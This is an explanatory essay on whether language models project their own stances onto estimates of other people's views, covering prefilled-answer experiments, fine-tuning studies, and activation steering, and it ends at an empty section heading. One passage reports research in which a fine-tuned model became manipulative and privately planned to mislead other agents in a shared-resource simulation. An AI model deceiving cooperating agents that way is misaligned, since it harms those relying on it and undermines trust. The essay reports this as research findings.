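The easiest way to give a model a different stance is to write one into the conversation. A chat model processes the whole conversation before each reply, including its own earlier replies, which the software calling it can replace with any text. A researcher can insert an answer that the model never gave, ask how many people would choose the same option, and then run the conversation again with the opposite answer to get a second estimate. The two conversations are otherwise identical, so any difference between the estimates, beyond chance, must come from the inserted answer. This rules out a slant in the training text as the cause of the difference, although such a slant could explain a correlation between a model's own answers and its estimates.

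In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B in this way. They ran the tests between February and June 2024, so the results come from models much weaker than the best models of December 2026. A second study in the paper varied the style of the prompts.

### How the experiment worked

Choi and colleagues reused the four stories that Ross and colleagues had given to Stanford students. One is the vote on individual or group term papers. In another, a shopper praises a supermarket, learns that a crew filmed the remarks, and must decide whether to sign a release for a television commercial. In a third, a driver caught speeding gets a ticket with several wrong details and can pay a $20 fine or contest the charge in court. In the fourth, someone votes for or against a cutback to the space programme in a referendum.

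Each conversation had four steps:

1. An opening instruction gave the model a character, such as a Korean woman named Min-ah Kim who is an undergraduate. There were 40 characters, ten for each combination of gender and nationality (Korean or European American).
2. The model received one story and a request to choose an option.
3. Choi and colleagues inserted one of the two options as the model's reply.
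4. They asked what percentage of "your peers" would choose each option, with the two figures adding up to 100%.

This produced 320 estimates per model. Choi and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero. The models often added unrequested explanations, so two of the researchers recorded the percentages from the replies by hand. That probably introduced little error, since the figure in each reply was clear.

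The researchers inserted the choices because the models' free choices were often too one-sided to leave two groups to compare. All 40 characters picked the same option in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story. GPT-4, for example, always chose the individual paper.

The gap for each story is the difference between two averages:

gap = estimated share choosing A when the model "chose" A − estimated share choosing A when it "chose" B

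Claude 3 Opus estimated that 60% of students would vote for individual papers when that was its assigned choice and 40% when its assigned choice was group papers, a gap of 20 points.

### What the models estimated

The table gives the gap in percentage points for each model and story, next to the gap among the Stanford students.

| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | Students, 1977 |
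|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Supermarket | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Traffic ticket | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Space programme | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | about 9 |
| Average | 7.8 | 13.7 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

The students' gap given here for the space story differs from the one in Choi and colleagues' paper. They list 17.2 points, but that is the average Ross and colleagues found across all four stories. Given that average and the other three gaps, the gap on the space story must have been about 9 points. GPT-4 and Llama 2 therefore had about twice the students' gap on that story, although Choi and colleagues describe them as close to human level.

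None of the 16 gaps ran in the opposite direction, and 12 were statistically significant. Choi and colleagues concluded that the models have a false consensus effect, generally weaker than the human one. But the averages don't show how erratic the models were from story to story. The students' gap was close to 20 points on three of the four stories, while Mixtral's ranged from less than 1 point to more than 40.

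In the traffic ticket story, all four models estimated that most students would pay the fine, whichever option the models were told they had chosen. Choi and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models reluctant to treat contesting a charge as normal, because it resembles defying the law. A simpler explanation is that the models had learned that most people pay small fines. Three of the four (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral) always contested the ticket when they could choose freely, yet estimated that 56% to 70% of students would pay, so at least in this story they did not assume that most people would choose as they did.

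Results from the supermarket and space stories weakly suggest the reverse. In the supermarket story, GPT-4 and Llama 2 always signed the release when free to choose, while Claude and Mixtral never did. Averaging each model's two estimates removes most of the influence of the assigned choice. The average estimate of how many students would sign was 63% for the two models that signed and 52% for the two that didn't. The space story shows an 8-point difference in the same direction. With two models on each side, this could easily be a coincidence.

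### Whether the assigned choice was the model's stance

Every estimate in this experiment came from a model playing a student, so the gap could reflect the character's stance rather than the model's own. The model might have been predicting that a student who signed the release would expect others to sign too.

The results for Korean and American characters give this reading some support. On the supermarket story, GPT-4's gap was 15.5 points for Korean characters and 1.0 for American ones, and Claude's was 31.0 and 20.0. Choi and colleagues also reproduce figures from Incheol Choi and Oona Cha's 2019 study of real students, where the gap on this story was 39 points for Koreans and 9 for Americans. A character's name and nationality should not change what GPT-4 itself favours, but they changed its gap in the same direction as in people. The match is inconsistent, though, since Mixtral's gap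 was about 40 points for both nationalities, and on the space story Claude's was 17 points for Americans and 1 for Koreans.

The inserted reply may also have left the model's stance unchanged. In an earlier test, reported in *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave six models 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, with and without a sentence that pointed to a wrong answer. One version of the sentence described the model as "initially confident" that the wrong answer was correct. With it, GPT-4's accuracy barely changed, from 72.7% to 72.5%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 49.7% to 40.7% and Llama 2 70B's halved, from 35.7% to 17.7%. So telling a model what it believes can change its answers a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the model. Even GPT-4 might be easier to sway on a question with no right answer, such as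 whether to appear in a commercial. Choi and colleagues did not check whether their inserted replies changed anything besides the estimates.

In another sentence, which they labelled "false consensus", Schmidgall and colleagues told the model that most of its colleagues believed the wrong answer. This reduced accuracy more than any other sentence in the set, to 62.5% for GPT-4 and 23.9% for GPT-3.5. It measures how far other people's supposed views influence the model's answer, which is the reverse of projection. Choi and colleagues object that the sentence may produce conformity, and designed their own experiment partly to avoid this.

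#### The inserted answer as an anchor

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a recently seen value, even an arbitrary one. If the word "sign" has just appeared in the conversation, signing may seem more common, no matter who chose it.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) measured anchoring, the influence of a suggested number on an answer, in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. On an index where 0 means the suggested number has no influence and 1 means the model repeats it, the median was exactly 0 for general-knowledge facts and between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities. Bose notes that using the suggested number may be rational when the prompt contains no other information.

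The question of whether students would sign a release is closer to the invented quantities, since a model is unlikely to have read a poll about it. The comparison is loose, because Bose's anchors were numbers and the inserted replies were choices. But it suggests that a large gap on an unfamiliar question may be weak evidence of a similar gap on familiar ones, such as support for redistribution.

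#### A fixed rule that most people agree

On the term paper, all 80 of Claude's estimates gave 60% to the assigned option and 40% to the other. On the space story, all 80 of GPT-4's did the same. A model that followed the rule "60% of people agree with whatever I chose" would produce exactly these figures without any information about students or space policy. A rule that x% of people agree produces a gap of 2x − 100 points, so changing the round number from 60% to 70% would double the gap from 20 to 40 points.

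Careful reasoning could also produce the same figures, because someone who starts from a Beta(2, 2) prior should give exactly these estimates. We therefore cannot distinguish these explanations by the size of the gap.

No model followed one rule throughout. In all 80 of its conversations about the ticket, including the 40 in which it had "chosen" to contest it, Claude estimated that 70% of students would pay the fine. A model might still fall back on the rule when it has no better guess. In that case, the gap would reflect how the model fills in a missing number and should shrink as the model learns more about the population.

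### How much evidence the experiment contains

Choi and colleagues compared the 40 estimates for one option with the 40 for the other, as they would have compared estimates from 80 students. But 80 students would have had different experiences to draw on, while the 40 characters differed only in name, gender and nationality. At temperature zero, a model also gives nearly the same reply each time it receives the same prompt. In 12 of the 32 sets of estimates, all 40 figures appear to have been identical.

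This makes very small differences look statistically secure. Llama 2's gap of 1 point on the supermarket story was statistically significant. The reported averages and test statistic imply that it came from four characters who answered 60% while the other 36 answered 70%. GPT-4's gap on the traffic ticket had a p-value below 0.001 because 10 characters, all men, answered 70% while the rest answered 60%. The test shows that a gap would probably recur with other names in the same story, but it doesn't measure whether the gap would recur with another story.

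For that question, the only observations are the four stories, so GPT-4's average gap of 7.8 points has a standard error of 4.4 points. None of the four models' averages would be significant at the 5% level, though the students' average would be, because their gaps were more consistent. Even so, the inserted answer probably had some effect, since none of the 16 gaps was negative. The size of the effect on a new question remains very uncertain.

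#### The check with free choices

In an appendix, Choi and colleagues report results from letting the models choose for themselves. They could calculate a gap only in the four cases where each option was chosen at least once.

| Model and story | Characters choosing each option | Gap with free choice | Gap with assigned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, space programme | 9 and 31 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
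| Llama 2 70B, space programme | 31 and 9 | 20.5 | 17.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus, traffic ticket | 20 and 20 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, term paper | 37 and 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

They concluded that the effect also appears with free choices. Only the two gaps on the space story were statistically significant, so the check supports that conclusion for one story and two models. The check is more useful as a test of the method, because in all four cases the gap with an inserted reply was within 3 points of the gap with a free choice. This suggests that inserting a reply did not create an effect that would be absent when the model made its own choice.

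The check does not rule out anchoring or a fixed rule, because a choice the model writes itself is still in the conversation when it makes its estimate. The two camps may also have differed in more than their choices. At temperature zero, a character's name, gender and nationality largely determine which option the model picks, and the same details may influence its estimate directly.

### Attempts with newer models

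Two projects from 2026 repeated the Stanford experiment on newer models, but neither produced gaps that can be compared with those in the table. *HumanStudy-Bench* covers ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, which chose freely at a temperature of 1. Its main scores measure, from 0 to 1, how far a simulated experiment supports the same conclusion as the human original. For studies of individual judgement, single models scored between 0.11 and 0.67. These scores average the false consensus study with three others, on anchoring, framing and judging probabilities, so they do not show which models had a false consensus effect.

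Bose also let simulated participants choose freely, then compared their estimates with the share of participants who had made the same choice. The estimates were 3.8 to 18.5 points too low, the opposite of the error expected from people who overestimate agreement. Bose treats this as an artefact, because repeated runs of one model produce the same choice far more often than different people do. If 95 of 100 simulated participants sign the release and each estimates that 80% of people would, their estimates are too low for the simulated group, even if 80% is a good guess about people. Bose recommends comparing the estimates with an outside population.

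Choi and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it compares two sets of estimates and doesn't require a true figure. Repeating it on a current model would take only a few hundred short conversations.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most informative addition would be a prompt that attributes the same choice to someone else. Instead of inserting a reply from the model, it could say that a student named Soo-min Choi decided to sign the release, then ask the same question about students. If the word "sign" acts as an anchor, the estimates should move about as far as they did with the model's own choice. If the gap were 20 points for the model's own choice and 18 for Soo-min's, only 2 points would depend on the choice being the model's. Krueger and Clement made this comparison with people and found that participants' own answers moved their estimates about twice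 as far as a stranger's did.

Other changes would test the remaining explanations:

- **The character:** Researchers could repeat the experiment without characters, or keep the character's choice in the conversation and then ask for the model's own estimate. If the gap disappeared outside the role, the model was probably predicting that a student would project.
- **The fixed rule:** They could ask about a group that should lean the other way, such as lawyers who specialise in privacy. A model that applies a rule would again estimate that 60% agree with its choice to sign.
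- **Missing knowledge:** They could use questions with well-known poll results. A gap that survived there would be more worrying, because a model that knows the polls has little use for its own choice as evidence.
- **The stance itself:** After inserting the choice, they could ask the model for its own view on a related question. If that answer did not change, there would be little reason to think that its stance had.

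The stories should also be new and numerous. Ross's stories have been in print since 1977, so a model may recognise them and have learned the expected result. Bose found signs of this with a famous conformity experiment, in which people hear a group give an obviously wrong answer about the lengths of lines. Llama 3.3 70B, playing an agreeable character and told which experiment it was in, went along with the group 46.2% of the time on the original task. When Bose replaced the lines with invented symbols, the rate fell to 3.8%.

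Even with all these controls, the prompt would still contain the choice when the model made its estimate. To test the influence of a stance that the prompt never mentions, researchers have to change the model.

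## Training a belief into a model and testing its judgements of others

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of examples, can give the model a new stance without putting that stance in the prompt. Researchers often leave the original network as it is and train an *adapter*, a small add-on that stores the change. They can then ask the model the same questions with and without the adapter.

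A difference between the answers of the two versions of the model is stronger evidence of projection than a correlation. Both versions share any slant from the pretraining text, so that slant cannot explain the difference. Anchoring cannot explain it either, because the prompt no longer contains a choice. The difference must come from the training examples, although these may teach the model more than a stance.

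### The before-and-after design

A full experiment on one policy has five steps:

1. Ask the model many times for its own view of the policy, with no role. In separate conversations, ask what percentage of the public supports it.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on examples that favour the policy but contain nothing about how popular it is.
3. Fine-tune a second copy in the same way on neutral examples of similar length and style.
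4. Ask both copies the questions from the first step again.
5. Repeat the experiment with examples that oppose the policy.

The neutral copy is a control for the side effects of fine-tuning, which can change a model's answers whatever the examples are about. *Carry-over* is the share of a deliberately produced change in a model's stance that reappears in its predictions of others:

carry-over = (change in forecast − control's change in forecast) / (change in own agreement − control's change in own agreement)

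Suppose a model agrees with a policy in 30% of runs and predicts that 48% of the public supports it. The table gives invented results for three copies of the model.

| Training examples | Own agreement, before and after | Forecast of public support, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 30% → 70% | 48% → 54% |
| Neutral | 30% → 30% | 48% → 49% |
| Against | 30% → 10% | 48% → 46% |

Training the model in favour of a view raised its own agreement by 40 points and its forecast of public agreement by 6. The control's forecast rose by 1 point although its stance did not change, so 1 of the 6 points is a side effect of training. The carry-over from stance to forecast is therefore (6 − 1)/40, or 12.5%. Public opinion has not changed and the training examples contained no information about it, so carry-over should be zero, or about 0.1% if the model counts its own stance as one more respondent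 among a thousand.

A carry-over of 12.5% means that a model that always agreed would forecast 12.5 points more support than one that never agreed. Carry-over is therefore on the same scale as the regression weight g and the 21.5-point gap among Stanford students.

Training the model to oppose the policy gives a second estimate, (−2 − 1)/(−20), or 15%. Researchers can also compare the two trained copies without using the control. The copies' forecasts differ by 8 points and their stances by 60, which gives 8/60, or 13.3%. The control is still needed to check whether training in each direction has the same effect.

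The carry-over estimate becomes unreliable if training barely moves the stance. A 2-point error in the forecast changes the estimate by 5 percentage points when the stance has moved 40 points, but by 40 percentage points when it has moved only 5.

Calculating carry-over does not require a poll. If true support were 54%, the forecast from the copy trained in favour would be exactly right, but the copy's stance would still have influenced it. Polls show whether this influence makes forecasts less accurate. They also identify the questions on which a model probably has good information about the public and therefore the least reason to rely on its own view.

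The training examples should express the belief without saying how common it is. A sentence such as "Like most people, I support this tax" would directly teach the model what to predict about others. So would survey results, which *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) uses for training. A model might also treat hundreds of one-sided statements as a sample of what people think, even if none of them mentions the public. To check for this, researchers can train another copy of the model on the same statements, attributed to somebody else.

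### Training beliefs about the self

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, used much of this design, but with beliefs about the self instead of opinions about policy. They used three pairs of opposed beliefs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. These come from Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, which holds that a single belief about oneself shapes a person's immediate thoughts, how they cope, what they notice and how they explain events.

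To make the training material, Wu and colleagues combined 173 everyday situations, such as a late bus, with questions such as "What went through your mind?" This produced 343 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote a short first-person reaction from each of the six beliefs, plus a neutral one. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each belief in ten open-weight models, from Qwen3 1.7B to Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model a 96-item inventory that clinicians had written for the study. Each item consists of a situation, a question and six replies, one for each belief. Nine clinically trained raters who did not know the answer key matched 79.5% of the replies to the intended belief.

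The inventory covers eight levels of Beck's theory, with 12 items at each. The training reactions were all immediate thoughts, so the main analysis used five levels that training had not covered: statements about oneself, rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events. Each item offered six replies, so the average share for a belief was 16.7% before training. After training, the models chose the trained belief more often at these levels, with increases ranging from 14 percentage points in Qwen3 1.7B to 24 in Llama 3.3 70B.

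In three of the models, training an adapter on neutral reactions made the model choose "worthy" replies 13.9 to 24.4 points more often, although the examples expressed no such belief. Models with adapters trained on the "worthy" belief chose those replies only 5.0 to 16.7 points more often than models with neutral adapters. Without the neutral adapters as a control, comparing the "worthy" adapters with the original models would have overstated the belief's effect, because the change came largely from fine-tuning itself.

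Averaging over all six beliefs removes the problem. A model picks one reply per item, so if it drifts towards "worthy" in general, it picks the other five beliefs less often, and the changes add up to zero.

### Judgements about Sam and Jordan

Wu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B on versions of the inventory about other people: one about "Sam" and another about "Jordan", who never appeared in any training example. Judgements about the model itself, Sam and Jordan moved by similar amounts, differing by at most 2.4 points.

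Llama 3.1 8B's judgements about itself shifted by 22.0 points. If the shift for Jordan, a stranger, was within 2.4 points of that, at least 89% of the change in self-judgement reappeared in the model's judgements of Jordan. The same calculation gives at least 87% for the other two models. These figures are much higher than the 12.5% in the invented example, though they measure something rather different from a forecast of public opinion.

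Wu and colleagues also ran the reverse condition, training on the same reactions but presenting them as Sam's thoughts. One further version used a thought record, in which the model writes down its own thoughts, and another used a therapy worksheet. The table shows how far each version moved the models' choices towards the trained belief. The last column shows how closely the belief stayed with whoever it was attributed to in training.

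| Model | Own replies | Sam's thoughts | Thought record | Worksheet | Owner effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0 | 16.5 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.2 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.9 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 11.6 | 3.4 |

Training on Sam's thoughts had at least about three-quarters of the effect of training on the model's own replies. After training on thoughts in which Sam feels incapable, the models chose "incapable" replies for themselves much more often.

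The owner effect is a difference between two differences. After training on Sam's thoughts, a model's view of Sam shifted further than its view of itself, and after training on its own replies, the reverse was true. The owner effect in Llama 3.1 8B was 3.8 points, so each difference would be 1.9 points if the two were equally large. The effect was statistically significant in all three models, so they distinguished somewhat between Sam's belief and their own. But it was small compared with a shift of about 20 points that applied to everyone.

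The Sam condition also gives evidence about what changed the judgements about Jordan. Training on Sam's thoughts shifted them about as much as it shifted the judgements about Sam. If a new belief about the self were the cause, this training should have had little effect on the judgements about Jordan. The models seem to have learned something about people in general from either kind of text, then applied it to themselves as well as to others. This differs from projection, which starts from one's own stance.

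### Why the result may not extend to public opinion

Sam and Jordan are invented, so no survey records how they would answer. A model asked about Jordan has only a name and a situation, so almost any change in its default picture of a person will change its answer. But it can draw on decades of polls when asked about support for redistribution. The large shifts for Jordan may therefore resemble the large gaps that Choi and colleagues found on some unfamiliar stories, and they are weak evidence about forecasts of opinion on familiar issues.

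A belief such as "I always get things wrong" also differs from an opinion about policy because no established group argues against it. Someone who supports a carbon tax, by contrast, knows that other people oppose it, and a model has read the arguments of both sides. The belief also sets a gloomy tone, and in much human writing a gloomy narrator describes other people the same way.

The scoring raises a more serious problem. Wu and colleagues didn't have the models write an answer or a percentage. They calculated the probability each model assigned to each of the six replies, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. Training makes sentences like the training examples more probable, so it could make the same kind of reply more probable for both Sam and Jordan without any judgement about them.

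A check by Wu and colleagues suggests that this happened to a large extent. They measured how probable each reply was after the prompt "Say something", which describes no situation, and subtracted that score from the reply's score in the inventory. The shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from over 20 points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. So most of the original shift was a preference for certain kinds of sentence, whatever the situation. They report this check for the model's answers about itself, but the same preference would affect its answers about Jordan.

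Counting only the top reply can also exaggerate a change. If training raises a reply's probability from just below the leading reply's to just above it, the item's score jumps from 0 to 1. A forecast in percentages would move only a little.

The instructions in training and in the main tests described the models as "an ordinary person talking with a counselor", so part of the effect may depend on that character. Without that description, or with the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant, the shift in the ten models fell to between 44% and 88% of its original size.

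#### Effects beyond the inventory

Other results show that training changed more than which sentences the models preferred. On factual questions that both versions of a model could answer correctly, versions with the "incapable" adapter gave 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability to an added "I don't know" option as versions with the "capable" adapter. The phrase appeared in only 4 of the 343 training reactions for "incapable".

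One of these extra tasks, a trust game, asked models to predict how a partner would behave. In the game, a player sends money to a partner, the amount grows, and the partner decides how much to return. Models with a negative belief about themselves expected a smaller share back than models with the matching positive belief, by 1.3 to 5.5 points depending on the model and belief. The game avoids the problem of familiar sentences. Its effect is much smaller than the one in the inventory, although the two scales are not strictly comparable. The result is still not clear evidence of projection, because a person who feels worthless may expect others to treat them badly without thinking that others feel worthless too.

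Wu and colleagues also produced part of the change without training, by *activation steering*, which adds a direction to a model's internal activations while it runs. They found the direction for each belief by averaging the difference between the trained and untrained models' activations on the 12 items about immediate thoughts. They then added it to the untrained model's activations, testing three depths and three strengths. Seven of the nine combinations moved choices towards the right belief at the untrained levels in Llama 3.1 8B, as did five in Qwen and five in Gemma. The largest shifts were 13.9 points in Llama, 5.8 in Qwen and 7.5 in Gemma, which were 30% to 60% of the shifts from training.

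This shows that a single direction carries part of the belief from one kind of question to another. Wu and colleagues did not report how steering affected judgements about Sam or Jordan, so the result does not show whether the same direction also carries the belief from the model's own stance to its judgements of other people.

### Training political and moral stances

No published experiment appears to have trained a political or moral stance into a model and then tested its forecasts of real groups' views. Several have trained in a stance without testing forecasts, and their results show what such a test would have to control for.

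Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 on left-leaning answers to 200 economics questions and a second copy on right-leaning answers. The answers were dry and factually defensible, and they mentioned no parties or politicians. Another model then rated the political lean of each copy's replies on a scale from 0 to 1. On topics the training had not covered, such as criminal justice and the environment, the average lean moved 0.168 to the left in the first copy and 0.186 to the right in the second. The open-weight model Gemma 3 12B shifted in the same directions but less, by 0.09 and 0.04.

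The before-and-after design requires these opposite movements. They also mean that a small set of examples can change a model's stance on many topics at once, by different amounts. This is another reason to measure the stance and the forecast on the same question.

As a control, Graham and colleagues trained a third copy of GPT-4.1 on balanced answers to the same economic questions. It ended up to the right of the original model, so the balanced answers were apparently further right than the model's starting point. If the control in the earlier example had dropped from 30% agreement to 26%, we would divide by a change in stance of 44 points instead of 40, and carry-over would be 11.4%. Neutral reactions about everyday events would probably be a safer control than balanced answers about politics, but even those moved the models in Wu and colleagues' experiment, so the control's stance has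 to be measured whatever its training examples contain.

Graham and colleagues also found an odd side effect on questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. Copies trained on right-leaning economics chose options such as "right" and "clockwise" in 54% or 55% of cases, compared with 39% to 42% for copies trained on left-leaning economics and 47% for the original model. This seems to reflect a link between words and to have little to do with political outlook. Similar links could shift forecasts, so a careful experiment would include some forecasts unrelated to policy, such as the share of people who stir their coffee clockwise.

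#### Sports teams and political answers

An experiment with sports teams shows what can go wrong if researchers train only one side. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5 32B to name favourite teams. One copy learned 99 answers from the American South, and the other learned 98 from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

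Both copies' political answers changed in much the same way. On a scale from 0 to 9, the original model rated its support for the US immigration enforcement agency ICE at 5, while both trained copies often rated it at 0. Both also supported gun rights more than the original did, and both supported abortion, so their answers didn't clearly lean towards either party. Someone who had trained only the Southern copy might have concluded that the Southern teams caused its support for gun rights.

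Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, since the original tends to deny having any. The experiment had no neutral control to test this. The trained copies' answers were also inconsistent. The original model rated its support for gay marriage at 9, while the copies occasionally gave a 1. When Terry asked the Southern copy to explain a rating of 1, one reply defended it, another said the answer should have been 9, and a third called marriage equality a basic human right. Dividing a change in forecasts by such an unstable change in ratings would give a carry-over figure with little meaning.

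#### A moral stance

The closest experiment with a moral stance is *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), by Lu, Dhanda and colleagues. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o to pursue its own interest in economic games, and another to balance self-interest against a Kantian concern for doing right, which involves asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They then gave both copies life-and-death dilemmas about self-driving cars.

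Both copies endorsed saving more lives, but they differed over whether they would buy a car programmed to do so. The self-interested copy was less willing to buy one when family members were at risk, while the moral copy's answer stayed the same whoever was in the car. Researchers could use this difference to test for projection by asking each copy what share of the public would buy such a car for their own family, then comparing the two estimates.

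A gap between the estimates would still be hard to interpret. The training examples came from games in which each player's payoff depends on what the other does, so the copies may have learned both preferences of their own and a way of reasoning about everyone's choices.

### When descriptions of others change the model

A model's beliefs about others can also influence its own behaviour. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3 32B, each on more than 12,000 synthetic news articles, research papers and forum threads about people who use AI assistants. The documents covered the same tasks for every copy, but the motive they gave the users differed between copies, such as helping others or exploiting them.

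The copy trained on documents about exploitative users trusted people less in general, as those documents would suggest. Its own character also changed. It scored highest on a questionnaire about manipulative and callous traits. Kumar and colleagues also placed it in simulated groups with four other models that normally managed a limited shared resource sustainably. All 15 groups exhausted the resource, and in every group the copy privately planned in the first month to mislead the others.

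This makes carry-over harder to interpret. If examples meant to change a model's stance first changed its beliefs about other people's views, and its stance then shifted to match, the formula would give a positive figure even though the stance had not affected the forecast. The interviews with politicians had the same problem, because some politicians may have adopted what they believed were their voters' views.

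*Story Imprinting* (2026) adds evidence that a model can take on the preferences of people it reads about. In one experiment, Kimi K2.6 was trained on 4,000 stories in which one character helps another with a task. In one version, the helper's body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets, but the helper never mentioned it and still gave good advice. After training, the model chose spreadsheet tasks less often for itself. In other experiments, the assistant picked up habits more readily from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, which it resembles less. Resemblance might also help explain why Sam's thoughts influenced the models' self-judgements so strongly, since Wu and colleagues told the models they were ordinary people.

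Models that make similar forecasts can also behave differently. Kumar and colleagues had their models play the trust game with a described partner, starting with $10. When the partner was an AI-assistant user with a record of ten generous exchanges, the copies that had read about helpful users and those that had read about exploitative ones both expected about $15 back if they sent everything. But the copies that had read about helpful users sent about $8.60, while the others sent only $3.70. Information about the partner had nearly equalised the forecasts but left a large gap in the amounts sent. If opinions work similarly, adding a poll to the prompt could correct a model's forecast without changing its stance.

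### Ordinary post-training as a natural experiment

Developers change a model's stance whenever they turn a newly pretrained network, or *base model*, into an assistant. Comparing the base model with the assistant gives a rough before-and-after test without any new training.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared base and assistant versions of Qwen2.5 as simulated survey respondents in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*. At four of the five sizes tested, the assistant version favoured kind, cautious and socially approved answers more than the base version did. They separately asked DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 32B and GPT-4.1 mini to answer as themselves, to play a described person, or to predict which option that person would choose. This bias was largest when the models answered as themselves and smallest when they predicted, but even the predictions were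 kinder than real people's answers.

Either partial carry-over or a slant in the training text that affects every kind of answer would produce this pattern. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask both the base and assistant versions of the same model for predictions. Neither of these two comparisons included that test.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, came closer. They tested three pairs of base and assistant models on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey, for Americans as a whole and for six groups, including Democrats and Republicans. The models either answered repeatedly as members of a group or directly estimated the percentage of the group who would choose each option. The table gives the average error, measured as the percentage of answers that would have to move to another option to match the survey results.

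| Model | Answers as a group member, base → assistant | Direct estimates, base → assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26.3 → 45.8 | 23.6 → 21.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8 → 37.2 | 27.8 → 28.5 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4 → 42.7 | 22.3 → 18.5 |

Post-training made the role-played answers much worse but improved direct estimates in two of the three models. This is encouraging because it shows that training a network to speak as one character need not make its forecasts worse. The assistant's stance could still have added some error to the estimates, because post-training also makes a model better at following a request for percentages, and that improvement could outweigh the added error. Grief-Albert and colleagues did not measure the models' own views, so nobody can check whether the remaining errors lean towards them.

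### A feasible test on real groups

Researchers already have most of what they need for the missing experiment. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) trained a separate adapter for each of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory and collected value ratings from a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans. They aimed to fit advice to a user's values and explicitly did not try to predict people's choices. But someone could ask the model, with each adapter in turn, how important Americans consider each value, and compare its estimates with the ratings.

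*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), by Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, is a better starting point for political opinions. They trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to take the most common positions of 13 American groups, including Democrats and Republicans, and held 265 survey questions out of training. They then tested whether the models had become more likely to flatter or give way to users. They did not report forecasts of what other groups think.

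The expected effect is small. On questions that divided the groups, models given the most effective training chose their own group's most common answer 40.6% of the time, while models trained on another group chose it 28.0% of the time. If 12.5% of that stance difference of about 12.6 points carried over into their forecasts, the forecasts would differ by 1.6 points. If the difference between two models' forecasts varied by 10 points from question to question, 200 questions would give a standard error of 0.7 points, just small enough to detect a 1.6-point difference. The party models would be the best ones to test first, because their stances differed most.

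A model trained on Democrats' answers may have learned something true about Democrats, so forecasting their views more accurately would not be projection. Asking the Democratic and Republican copies about a third group, such as people in another country, would reduce this problem, because neither copy was trained on that group's answers.

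## Steering a model's preferences through its internal activations

Fine-tuning can change more in a model than its stance. Activation steering changes only the intermediate results that the model calculates while it reads and writes, and leaves its trained weights as they are. Researchers can turn the change on for one question and off for the next. Outside researchers can do this only with open-weight models, because the companies behind GPT and Claude don't give users access to these calculations.

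### How activation steering works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds numbers to these lists, and the model computes its next-word probabilities from the last layer's lists.

A list of 4,096 numbers defines a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Some properties of a text correspond roughly to a direction in this space, so points further along the direction tend to come from texts with more of the property. To find a direction for preferences, a researcher records the activations while the model considers things it likes and things it dislikes. The simplest method is to subtract the average of the disliked set from the average of the liked set. Another is to fit a *linear probe*, a formula that predicts the preference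 from the activations:

predicted preference = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w · x is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The weights also define the direction in which the predicted preference rises fastest.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the preference, but the model might make no use of it. To find out, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

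steered activations = x + c × s × w/|w|

In this formula, |w| is the length of w, s is the typical length of the activations at that layer, and c sets the strength of the push. With c = 0.06, the push is 6% as long as a typical list of activations. A negative c pushes the opposite way. If the model's choices shift one way as c rises and the other way as c falls, the direction influences them.

Any large disturbance might change what a model does, so researchers repeat the experiment with a push of the same size in a random direction. This control is necessary but easy to pass, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is almost perpendicular to w. A random push typically moves the activations only 1/64 as far along w as an equal push along w itself. If the random push doesn't change the model's behavior, the choice of direction matters, but w could still represent something related to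 a preference, such as a readiness to say "yes", rather than the preference itself.

### A direction for the assistant's preferences

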